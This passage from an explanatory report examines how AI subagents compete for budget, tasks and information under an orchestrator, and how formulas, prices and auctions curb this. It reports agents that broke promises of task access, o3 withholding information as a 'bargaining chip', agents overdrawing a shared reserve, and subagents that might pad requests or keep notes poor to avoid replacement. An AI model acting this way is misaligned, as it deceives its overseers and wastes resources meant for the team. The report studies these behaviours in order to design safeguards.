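In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made access to work the scarce resource. They ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 per day, plus a small amount for each model call. In most of the worlds, an agent dropped out when its energy reached zero. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity tasks per day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but had no instructions on how to use these powers.

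In six worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to assign tasks. In six others, they held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned tasks at random.

| | Elected agent assigns tasks | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 52 | 34 |
| Loans | 13 | 5 |
| Promises of access to tasks | 10 | 0 |
| Votes traded for access | 3 | 0 |
| Average longest run of days without a task | 4.2 | 5.7 |

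Promises and vote trades appeared only where the winner had something to give. In one case, a candidate offered a rival one of the three task slots in return for support, won the election, and then gave all three slots to other agents. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Zhang and Shang counted such a promise as broken only if the candidate won and could have kept it. By that standard, agents kept four of the ten promises and broke one.

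Random assignment ended the trade in access, but tasks went unassigned on about 2.7 more days per world, and agents waited longer for a turn. The elected agents, however, gave themselves a larger share of the tasks.

The agents still competed for access in four further worlds where an agent with no energy could carry on as before. Gifts and loans almost disappeared, but the agents made 36 promises of access and traded votes for access five times. Only the DeepSeek agents made more promises than in matching worlds where energy mattered, so this may be specific to one model family. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the argument that subagents have nothing to compete for because they don't care about their own survival.

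### Descriptions that candidates write themselves

Some lobbying happens before a subagent has done any work. An orchestrator chooses its subagents from descriptions that the developer usually writes, but it can also use agents from other companies, which write their own descriptions.

In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a 2025 standard for agents that work together, an agent describes itself in a file called an agent card. The card includes free text about the agent's skills, which the orchestrator's model reads when deciding whether to use the agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 such cards, so the practice is still rare in public. A card can carry a digital signature, but they point out that the signature shows who published the card, not whether its claims are true.

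Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that an agent's card is more informative about what the agent does than about how well it does it. A translation service gains little from requests for tax advice it can't handle, so its interests roughly match the orchestrator's on what kind of work it should get. Their interests differ on quality, because a mediocre service also benefits from being chosen. Companies could also train a model to write cards that win customers, which may make the claims less accurate, as happened with El and Zou's sales pitches.

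In Shi, Ma and colleagues' experiment, the allocators saw a public rating of each recipient at the start. Some allocators that rank highly as chatbots, such as GPT-5, relied more on these ratings than on later results, and gave too many questions to recipients with good ratings and mediocre results. The recipients hadn't written the ratings, but a subagent's flattering description of itself could have the same effect.

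### Restricting what subagents can say

Milgrom and Roberts's first two remedies, limiting access and changing the decision criteria, are easier for an orchestrator than for a firm, because a program can apply them to every message. But both also keep out some useful information.

A developer can start by requiring subagents to use a fixed report format, with fields for the tests run, the tests passed, the tokens used and any obstacles. This leaves no room for flattery, and it makes selective reporting harder, because a subagent that lists five passes must also list how many tests it ran. But the format has no place for information the developer didn't foresee. For example, a subagent may discover that the task rests on a mistaken assumption and have no field to report it in. A short free-text field would help, especially if the program that sets budgets never reads it.

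When the orchestrator can't verify needs, a coarse scale may lose little, since exact figures wouldn't be credible anyway. But where the boundaries fall affects whether subagents exaggerate. Suppose the subagent that wants 12 units more than it needs must report either "low", for needs up to 50, or "high", and the orchestrator plans to give 25 units for "low" and 75 for "high". The subagent does better to say "high" whenever it needs more than 38, so it will exaggerate if its need is between 38 and 50. With the boundary at 26, it never gains by exaggerating.

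Hiding subagents' identities stops the orchestrator from favouring a familiar name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that the model labels an orchestrator sees affect which subagents it trusts, and that hiding the labels helped more consistently than two other defences. But a name can carry information about ability. It can also reveal that three agreeing reports come from copies of one model, which may share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three different models. A program could hide the names and tell the orchestrator only which reports come from the same model.

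Measured track records can replace much of the information in names and self-descriptions. Shi, Ma and colleagues compared their models with a simple rule that gave each question to one of the recipients with the best results so far. The rule's efficiency was 122, compared with 69 for the most efficient model. The comparison favours the rule because the rule ignored fairness and the models saw only the last three rounds of history, but the gap is large.

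A new subagent has no track record, and an established subagent's record is little help in predicting how it will do on an unusual task. Short records are also unreliable. After 20 tasks, the measured success rate of a subagent that succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the orchestrator can't reliably tell it from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Subagents' descriptions of themselves are most useful in these cases, so an orchestrator that ignores them altogether may keep choosing the subagents it already knows. Giving newcomers a few small trial tasks would waste fewer resources than trusting their claims.

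Limiting appeals makes it harder for a subagent to succeed by repeating a request. If an orchestrator wrongly grants a weak request 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a subagent that asks four times has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could allow one request per decision, but then a subagent whose tools fail after a refusal can't ask for help, as subagents could in Feng, Li and colleagues' system. It would be better to accept a second request only if it includes new tool output, such as an error message. Or each subagent could have two appeals for the whole task, which would give it a reason to save them for serious problems and so make each appeal more informative.

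The developer can also restrict private messages between subagents. In versions of the Hierarchical Game without a manager, agents contributed something in 59% of cases when they couldn't communicate, 70% when they could only send private messages, and 92% when they could speak publicly. Gemini contributed less often with only private messages than with no communication. Public messages let everyone see a proposed deal, but all the subagents have to read them, and subagents can copy arguments that worked for others.

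Allocation by formula limits lobbying the most, because the orchestrator no longer makes a decision that anyone could influence. But it ignores any information that the formula doesn't use. This loss is small when subagents are about equally productive and large when they aren't. The details of the formula matter too. When Shi, Ma and colleagues' allocation rule chose among the best six of the 12 recipients, its efficiency was 34, about the same as random assignment. Subagents may also try to manipulate the formula's inputs. If it counts completed tasks, for example, they have a reason to split one task into three.

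How much an orchestrator should restrict lobbying depends on how much the subagents' interests differ from its own. *Strategic Information Transmission in the Employment Relationship* (Blume and Deimen, 2024) combines Crawford and Sobel's model with a model of employment contracts. When the conflict of interest is extreme, the best contract gives the boss as little discretion as possible and rules out communication. When there is little conflict, it does the opposite. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator could let subagents trained on a team reward argue freely for what they need. For agents from outside companies that earn money from every task they win, it could allocate resources using a formula and measured results.

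## Hoarding budget, information and position

Formulas and fixed report formats leave a subagent little room to lobby, but it can still keep spare budget that another subagent needs, withhold a finding, or work in a way that makes it hard to replace.

### Budgets that expire

Slack, or spare budget, often starts as sensible caution. Suppose subagent A has 100 units for a task with two halves. In the first half, *x* units produce work worth 6√*x*. In the second half, the 6 is replaced by either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and A learns which only when it gets there. The average is still 6, so A maximizes its expected output by saving 50 units for the second half.

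If A's productivity turns out to be 2, its 50 units are far more than it can use well. If subagent B has 64 units and a productivity of 8, moving 43 of A's units to B would lower A's output by 8.9 and raise B's by 18.8. But if A's score depends only on its own output, and A loses whatever it doesn't use, it will use all 50 units unless it has to pay for them.

Most US government agencies work under a similar rule. Any discretionary money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year goes back to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, predicted that agencies would save for emergencies early in the year and then rush to spend what was left on less valuable things.

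They tested this on 14.6 million purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. This doesn't prove waste, because it can be reasonable to wait until needs are clear. But Liebman and Mahoney also had quality ratings for 686 large computing projects, based on costs, delays and the judgment of agencies' chief information officers. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating.

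Agencies may have a second reason to spend everything. If an agency returns money, Congress may conclude that the agency needs less and cut its next budget. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An orchestrator creates the same incentive when it bases a subagent's budget on past use. Most subagent instances have no future budget to protect, but training across many linked tasks could still reward the habit of spending everything.

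### Gaming a shared computing cluster

People who share computers have behaved similarly. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for dividing a cluster of machines among users who may lie about their needs. In a talk on this work, Ghodsi and colleagues described a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. To raise that figure, users ran loops that did no useful work. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data processing, users who found the map quota too low ran map work in the reduce slots.

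The busy loops are the closest parallel to a subagent that wastes tokens to protect its budget. They also show a weakness in budgets based on measured use, since wasted work counts as use too.

A scheduler that tries to keep every machine busy can also reward lying. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users run tasks that each need one processor and two gigabytes. The memory runs out at 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle. If one user claims to need two processors per task, the scheduler will favour that user, because 50 such tasks would seem to use all the processors as well as all the memory.

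### Dominant resource fairness

Many clusters divide a single resource by max-min fairness. Users who want less than an equal share get what they want, and the others split the rest equally. If one of three users wants 20%, the other two get 40% each. Nobody gains useful capacity by asking for more than they need.

Ghodsi and colleagues extended this to several resources. Their rule gives every user the same share of its dominant resource, which is the resource its tasks need the largest fraction of. Their example uses processors and memory, but it works equally well with searches and tokens. Suppose an orchestrator has 9 searches and 18,000 tokens. For each document, subagent A needs 1 search and 4,000 tokens, while subagent B needs 3 searches and 1,000 tokens.

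| Subagent | Searches | Tokens | Documents | Share of dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12,000 | 3 | 2/3 of the tokens |
| B | 6 | 2,000 | 2 | 2/3 of the searches |

If A falsely claims to need 2 searches per document, the rule gives it 4.5 searches and 9,000 tokens. A now has more searches but only enough tokens for 2.25 documents, three quarters of a document fewer than if it had told the truth.

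The rule ignores how valuable each subagent's work is, so, like an equal split, it does the most harm when some subagents are much more productive than others. It also doesn't penalize overclaiming that looks harmless. A subagent that needs 20% but claims a third gets a third and is no worse off, while the others get less.

Past allocations don't count either, so a user who took a lot yesterday has the same claim today. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) studies a version that evens out users' totals over time. With one resource, a user can then gain by misreporting, but by at most 50%. The user gains only by asking for too little, and finding the right misreport requires knowing everyone's future needs.

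### Evidence that AI agents take too much

None of the experiments described here tests whether a subagent keeps spare tokens while another runs short. The nearest evidence is in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where four agents, all from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family, drew on a simulated renewable energy reserve. The agents preserved the reserve when demand was within its peak rate of renewal. When energy was scarcer, agents from all three families overdrew it. In one scarce setting, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the peak rate.

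However, the researchers had told each agent to maximize its own continued operation. Taking too much from a reserve also differs from keeping resources one doesn't need.

Poor planning and software faults can also look like hoarding. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives a single model six problems and one budget for all of them, so the model has no competitors. When the budget was very tight, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had spent the budget on the others. *AgentRM* (Jianshu She, 2026) examined more than 40,000 issue reports from six agent frameworks and found that "zombie" processes were among the common causes of unresponsive systems. In a test, a resource manager that clears them reduced the number of zombie agents from 29 to zero. An experiment on hoarding would need to show that subagents keep more resources when doing so benefits them.

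### Withholding information that is free to share

The evidence on information is more direct. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents that lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four of 100 pieces of information. Every agent could see who held each piece, could send as many messages as it liked, and kept a copy of whatever it sent. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue, although it earned revenue only from the tasks it completed itself.

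A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed about 204 tasks. To find out why models did worse, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies. The table shows the output of five of the eight models as a percentage of the program's. The last column gives the share of the models' private thoughts that mentioned withholding, bargaining or putting themselves first.

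| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Thoughts with such language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |

Even moderate withholding can make an agent much less likely to get everything it needs. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If a task needs four pieces of information from other agents, and each has a 60% chance of arriving, the agent gets all four only 13% of the time the first time it asks for them.

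The evidence for deliberate hoarding is strongest for o3. One of its agents called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. But the 39.3% figure comes from matching word patterns, and "leverage" alone counted as a match, even though a model could use it to mean simply "use". Another o3 agent planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". It apparently misunderstood the rules and thought it would lose what it sent.

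Neglect or overload seems more likely to explain o3-mini's poor result than a failure to cooperate, which Yadav and colleagues blame here too. When requests were automatic, o3-mini still answered 77% of them, but the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95% to 61%. An agent that has everything it needs for a task but doesn't submit it isn't hoarding. o3-mini may have struggled with the many incoming requests.

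In the study, some withholding appeared deliberate, mainly by o3, and some was plain neglect. All eight models date from 2025, and there was no orchestrator whose favour they could win. The results are therefore a baseline for how much models withhold when they have nothing to gain, and competition could increase it. More explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once raised agents' output by 83% for o3 and 99% for GPT-5-mini.

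### Subagents that are hard to replace

A subagent can hoard its position by leaving files that nobody else understands, or by keeping the state of its work only in its own context. Managers do something similar in the "scorched earth" version of Scharfstein and Stein's model of rent-seeking.

Suppose a better subagent could finish a job with 20 fewer units of budget than the current one, but would first need 30 units to work out what the current one has done. The orchestrator should keep the current one. With good notes, the better subagent might need only 5 units to catch up, and switching would save 15. Poor notes therefore help a weaker subagent keep its position, whether or not it intended this.

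The studies described here don't show subagents writing poor notes on purpose. A subagent may do so because its training rewarded only the finished work. A researcher could test for a strategic motive by telling some subagents that good notes will lead to their replacement, and others that the notes won't affect who continues the job. If the first group wrote worse notes, neglect alone wouldn't explain the difference.

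### Getting unused budget back

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes limits that apply jointly to a parent agent and its subagents. Whatever the parent gives its subagents comes out of its own budget. Without this rule, a subagent with a limit of 30 units could start four subagents of its own and give each of them another 30.

The parent keeps a shared pool, typically 10–15% of the total budget, and each subagent returns its unused budget to the pool when it finishes. Suppose a parent with 100 units keeps 10 and gives 30 to each of three subagents. If the first uses only 18, the pool grows to 22. The second can then use its own 30 units plus 15 from the pool, which leaves 7 in the pool for the third.

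Ye and Tan tested budget limits on 50 research topics, each with a team of three agents. No team exceeded its total budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the program stopped it. The program counts the tokens in a model call only after the call ends, so it can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the limit.

In a second test, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Pairs with a token limit and at most three rounds used 90% fewer tokens than pairs with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited pairs solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the others. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

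A pool doesn't help if a subagent wastes its spare tokens before it finishes. Granting tokens in stages limits how much it can waste. If the orchestrator grants 25 units at a time and reviews the results before granting more, a subagent never holds more than 25 unused units. Each review uses tokens, though, and a subagent could learn to make early results look promising. Even without such manipulation, reallocating tokens partway through a task doesn't always help. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found no improvement when they tried it on coding tasks.

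A subagent should also lose nothing by returning units. The US Department of Justice can carry unused computing money into the next year, and Liebman and Mahoney found no year-end spike in that spending and no drop in quality, though the quality result comes from one agency and few contracts. Carrying money over is pointless if Congress then cuts the next budget by the same amount. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, an agency safe from such cuts could achieve the same value with 87% of the money. An agency with only a 50% chance of being safe still got almost three quarters of that gain.

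If an orchestrator's code bases each subagent's budget on what other subagents used for similar work, a subagent's own savings never reduce its later budget.

A developer could reward subagents for returning unused units. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents earn credits when others borrow resources they have donated, and lose credits when they borrow. The scheme suits agents that start with fixed shares. But if subagents choose how much to request, one that needs 40 units could ask for 100, return 60 and collect the credits.

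### Estimating needs instead of asking

The orchestrator can avoid requests altogether. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's method, ZEBRA, does this with its estimated curves, which give the quality of a phase with budget *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bx*)),

where *a* is the highest quality the phase can reach and *b* is how quickly it gets there. The first dollar spent on a phase improves quality at a rate of *ab*. If that is less than the same dollar would bring elsewhere, the phase gets nothing. The estimates come from the task and a description of the phases, so a subagent can't raise its budget by padding a request.

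However, the method leaves some money unused because it divides the budget only once, before work begins. In the coding experiment, 20% of the budget went to phases that didn't use it, compared with 30% when the model split the budget directly, although no subagent was hoarding in either case.

The estimates are also expensive. When the budget was half the unconstrained budget, they cost about a third as much as the budget. ZEBRA still beat an equal split that had 60% more money. But when Hamri and Talgam-Cohen deducted the cost of the estimates from the budget in the question-answering task, ZEBRA's advantage over the model's own split was no longer significant at the tighter budget. The method is therefore better suited to large tasks.

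A simpler rule divided the budget in proportion to what each phase had used in earlier unconstrained runs. It also beat the model's own split and nearly matched ZEBRA. Subagents that knew about this rule could inflate their usage, as the search company's users did with busy loops.

### Shared notes and routine replacement

Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that automatic replies can keep agents from withholding information. When a program answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini each completed more than 90% of the possible tasks. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 14%, partly because it asked for too little. A shared file has a similar effect, because no subagent can withhold a finding once it is in the file, but the other subagents still have to look for it.

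Writing the notes also takes tokens. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) models this problem as a game in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to acquire information for another agent. Training could reward this effort. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains agents on team discussions in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings. The program that runs the discussion has a record of what each agent has seen, so it can score every message. Notes on open-ended research would be harder to score, although tool logs would at least show which sources a subagent had opened.

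The orchestrator can test the notes by routinely replacing subagents. It pauses one partway through a job and gives the notes to a new instance. If the new instance can't continue, the orchestrator can ask the paused subagent to fill the gaps. A handover that takes 5 units of work, once in every 100 units, adds 5% to the total work. If handovers come at random times, subagents have to keep their notes up to date.

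Ye and Tan's contracts state a task's inputs, tools, outputs and tests of success, so the orchestrator can more easily replace a subagent by creating a new one to fit the contract. But a contract written at the start can't include what the subagent has learned since, such as which approaches failed. A developer could give subagents a reason to record this by basing part of their training reward on how well their replacements do.

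## Internal prices and auctions

Contracts and handover tests help an orchestrator catch a subagent that keeps too much. A price would give the subagent a reason to ask for less. Suppose the orchestrator charges 0.5 per unit of budget, measured on the same scale as the value of the work. Subagent A, with a productivity of 6, gains 0.5 from its 36th unit and less from any more, so it buys 36. Subagent B, with a productivity of 8, buys 64. This is the best split of the 100 units, and neither subagent had to report its productivity.

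Subagents no longer gain by exaggerating. If A bought the 69 units it could win earlier by claiming a productivity of 12, its output would rise by 13.9 but its bill would rise by 16.6. The orchestrator can find the right price by trial, raising it when the two subagents ask for too many units in total and lowering it when they ask for too few. At 0.4, they would ask for 156 units, so the price should rise. At 0.6, they would ask for only 69, so it should fall.

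### What a subagent could pay with

A price works only if the subagent loses something by paying it. Suppose two subagents each get 50 credits for a task, and leftover credits are worthless. Both will spend all 50, however productive they are, so they will split the budget equally. Such credits are still useful when there are several resources, because a subagent that mostly needs searches can spend its credits on those and leave the tokens to others. But a subagent will buy less than it can afford only if leftover credits count towards its training reward or buy something in a later task.

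A subagent could also give up a share of the reward that its work later earns, which requires no stock of credits. Or it could give up priority, going to the back of the queue after it uses the orchestrator's attention. Losing priority matters only to a subagent that will need the queue again, or whose training reward depends on later tasks.

### Bidding before language models

Computer scientists used bidding long before language models. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager program announced a task, other programs replied with bids that described how well suited they were to it, and the manager awarded the contract, with no payment involved.

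John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm, from the 1980s, added payment. Simple if-then rules bid for the right to act, and each winner paid its bid to the rule that had acted before it. The last rule collected the reward for the finished task. Over many repetitions, this passed credit back to the early rules that made later success possible. In the 1990s, Eric Baum built on the idea in his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

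*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) applies Baum's approach to language models. Its agents all run on one frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Among the agents whose prompts fit the situation, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward. Every agent also pays rent between tasks. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and makes altered copies of rich ones. It sets each new agent's bid slightly above those of its rivals so that the agent gets at least one chance to act, and the bid never changes afterwards.

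On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs started at 15.9% correct and reached 57.0% in the best run. The same model working alone without that limit scored 51.9%. The agents averaged 43.9% across runs, so the economy didn't reliably beat the single model.

### An auction without payments

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction to choose which model does each part of a task. Each candidate states its confidence, and a separate program corrects this figure using the model's record on public benchmarks. If *p* is the corrected confidence and *c* is a measure of the model's price and slowness, the bid is

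*p*^γ − β*c*,

where γ is at most 1 and β sets how much cost matters. The highest bid wins. Suppose γ is 0.5, a strong model has a confidence of 0.81 and a cost of 0.8, and a cheap model has a confidence of 0.64 and a cost of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the strong model wins by 0.82 to 0.79. With β at 0.5, the cheap one wins by 0.75 to 0.50.

The correction matters more than the auction. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single strong model.

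| Benchmark | Auction with stated confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| SPIQA (scientific figures) | −1.3 | +8.7 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | −4.0 | +2.0 |

On four of the five benchmarks, an auction that accepted the models' claims as true did worse than no auction. Some of the gains in the last column are also smaller than they look. AIME has only 30 questions, so 3.8 points is about one question. On MMLU-Pro, half of the gain came from splitting the task into steps, and most of the rest came from giving the correction program information about which answers were right, which a system in ordinary use often wouldn't have.

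The winning model pays nothing in Agora, so nothing discourages it from claiming more confidence. This does little harm while the models are frozen, because the correction matches how they usually report confidence. If training rewarded them for being selected, they could all learn to claim 99%, and the correction could no longer be used to tell them apart.

### Charging for a place in the queue

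*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) charges the agents that make requests. These clients, which can be agents from earlier in a workflow, compete for models that can each handle only a few requests at once. In a double auction, clients bid and models submit asking prices. A central program uses past results to predict the quality, delay and cost of each pairing, then chooses the pairings with the highest total value after costs.

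Each client pays the cost of its service plus a pivot charge equal to the net gain that other clients lose because of its request. Suppose a model can serve only one request, at a cost of 2, and the service is worth 10 to one client and 7 to another. The first client wins and pays 7, which is 2 for the service and 5 for the net gain the other client missed. Bidding more than 10 wouldn't lower that price, and bidding less than 7 would lose the client a service worth more to it than the price, so the client can't do better than an honest bid.

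The proof of honesty covers only the clients. Liu, Guo and colleagues assume that the models' reported costs are accurate, because the central program can count the tokens each model uses. The design therefore suits subagents that compete for a shared tool or model better than providers that compete for work.

In tests on three sets of questions, the system cost 27% less than the cheapest alternative on one, 16% less on another and 3% more on the third. Much of the saving came from sending follow-up questions to a model that still had the earlier conversation in memory. These results are good evidence for the predictions, but they provide little evidence about honest bidding, which the researchers tested only with simulated bidders that followed fixed strategies.

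### Buying and reselling a task

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let agents learn how much to bid. An agent buys a task in its current state, does one step of the work, and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward. Each agent's profit is what it receives minus what it paid for the task and spent on computing.

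Suppose an agent expects to sell its result for 50 cents after spending 10 on computing. The task is worth 40 cents to it, so it makes nothing if it wins with a bid of 40 and 10 cents if it wins with a bid of 30. Bidding below the true value, known as shading, raises the profit from each win but makes winning less likely. The language models stay frozen, and a small neural network attached to each one learns the value of a task and how far to shade. In the most successful method, the network lowers its bid a little after each win and raises it after each loss.

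Internal markets need competition. When a simulated translation market had only one agent for each step, the only possible buyer could bid almost nothing. The agents before it then couldn't cover their computing costs and dropped out, until no translations got through. With two slightly different agents at each step, two of the four learning methods kept the market going. With four agents at each step, all four methods did.

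Gemp and colleagues also built a market for answering research questions, in which agents with access to different documents competed to add evidence.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.03 cents |
| One agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.06 cents |
| Market of small models, best learning method | 73.4% | 0.10 cents |
| Market of small models, standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.05 cents |

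The best market performed nearly as well as the large model at a tenth of the cost, but with the standard learning method the market did worse than a single small model. That method counted any profit below the past average as a failure, so when competition reduced profits, agents learned to bid less when they needed to bid more. Nearly half of the best market's cost went to a central model that rated each agent's relevance to the question, so the market still relied on something like an orchestrator.

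An auction can also be used to decide when to stop working. In a mathematics test, agents bidding to improve an answer competed against one bidding to submit it. With the auction, 74.8% of the final answers were correct, with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. Accuracy was 72.6% with 0.24 revisions when an orchestrator decided by judgment, and 71.8% when every answer was revised twice.

### Bidding a share of the reward

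In Gemp and colleagues' market, an agent that pays 30 cents for a task and then ruins it loses the 30 cents. In Xu and colleagues' swarms, agents bid a share of the eventual value, so an agent that promised 80% loses nothing it already had if the value turns out to be zero. Xu and colleagues discourage careless bids by training the bids on the total reward.

The bids helped both to choose who acts and to divide the credit. In the Minecraft task, with the same trained actions, bidding earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best of three other coordination methods. In a separate training run that kept the auction but divided the credit at random, the reward reached about 31 instead of 42.

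### Which agents have something at stake

A payment can influence an agent's behaviour only if it affects the agent's training, its survival or what it can do later.

| Design | What the winner pays | What the payment affects |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Nothing | Nothing |
| IEMAS | The cost of service and a pivot charge | The client's profit |
| Economy of Minds | Its bid, to the previous agent | Which prompts survive and get copied |
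| Sequential auctions | Its bid, to the previous agent | The training of a small bidding network |
| Self-orchestrating swarms | A share of the value, to the previous agent | The training of the agent's actions |

Agora uses only the arithmetic of an auction. In Economy of Minds, agents can get rich or go bankrupt, but they can't change their bids, so selection could favour influence seeking only through their prompts. Only the last two designs train part of each agent on that agent's earnings.

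### Dividing a resource in proportion to bids

Most of these auctions give the whole prize to one winner, but an orchestrator can also divide a budget among all the bidders. Under the proportional rule, if there are *C* units and agent *i* bids *b*ᵢ, it receives

*C* · *b*ᵢ/Σ*b*ⱼ

and pays its bid. The formula is the same as in the contest between departments for a budget of 40. The difference is that the departments wasted their effort, whereas here the orchestrator collects the credits.

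If A and B treated the price as fixed at 0.5, they would bid 18 and 32 and get the best split, 36 to 64. But each takes into account that a higher bid also raises the price it pays, so both bid less. In equilibrium they bid about 11 and 13, and the split is 45 to 55.

| Productivities of A and B | Total with equal shares | Total with the proportional rule | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
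| 6 and 8 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 2.8 and 9.6 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 100 |

The rule does better than equal shares in both cases, even though the orchestrator knows nothing about how productive the subagents are. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that self-interested bidding always yields at least three quarters of the best possible total value.

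They also had agents based on Gemini Pro play this game. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, receive half of the resource and make a profit of 0.50. If both bid 0.1, they still receive half each but make 0.90. An agent whose rival bids 0.1 could increase its profit to 1.21 by bidding about 0.35.

When the prompt told agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, their bids settled at the equilibrium. When it described a game of ten rounds and explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, they cut their bids. In one game, an agent lowered its bid to 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2, noted that its profit had still risen to 0.57, and kept its bid there. The prompt had suggested this strategy, including punishing a rival that bid high, so the experiment shows that the model can carry out the strategy but not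 that it would come up with it unprompted.

Low bids don't necessarily hurt the principal, because the split stays the same if all bids fall by the same proportion. They do hurt if unequal subagents settle on the same low bid, since the split is then equal and the total in the second row falls from 95.5 to 87.7. In larger groups, agents that saw only the sum of all bids behaved erratically and failed to cooperate, so hiding individual bids may help.

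### Matching without prices

Some resources can't be divided, such as a tool that only one subagent can use at a time. An orchestrator can assign these without payment by asking each subagent to rank them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares several rules for doing this, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. Each agent knew all the others' preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible.

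As described earlier, the models often gained by misreporting under the Boston rule. That rule makes each acceptance final immediately, so an agent that loses its first choice may find its second already taken. Deferred acceptance removes the incentive to misreport by keeping every acceptance provisional until the end, so asking for its first choice never harms an agent's chances of getting its second.

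A third rule starts with deferred acceptance, then removes requests that blocked another agent without helping the one that made them, and runs the process again. It can give the applicants better matches, but an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Models that tried to exploit this often ended up with a worse partner, perhaps because they misunderstood the rule or tried to be too clever.

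| Rule | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, each picks the best remaining option | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Deferred acceptance with blocking requests removed | 87% | about 70% |

The human figures come from other experiments, and those in the first row used different instructions. Even so, the models seem better than people at recognizing when honesty is the best strategy. But under another rule that rewards honesty, in which agents trade places in cycles, Gemini was honest only about 70–90% of the time. A proof that honesty is the best strategy is therefore less useful if the model can't follow the rule. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) similarly found that simpler auction interfaces improved bidding across four model families, although its evidence on matching was less clear.

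GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning in this study. A model that reasons for longer might find the profitable misreports that these agents missed, so the harder rule may not remain safe.

Formal rules also produced stable matches much more often than negotiation between agents did. A match is stable when no two agents would both rather have each other than the partners they got. When the system paired agents at random to talk, at most 60% of the matches in any setting were stable. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time.

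### Bidders that misjudge themselves

A subagent can limit its purchases to what it can use if it knows what that is. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success and token use on 93 software tasks, then calculated what each should charge to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. If an attempt costs 10 cents, the break-even price is 33 cents for a model that expects to succeed 90% of the time and $1.50 for one that expects to succeed 60% of the time.

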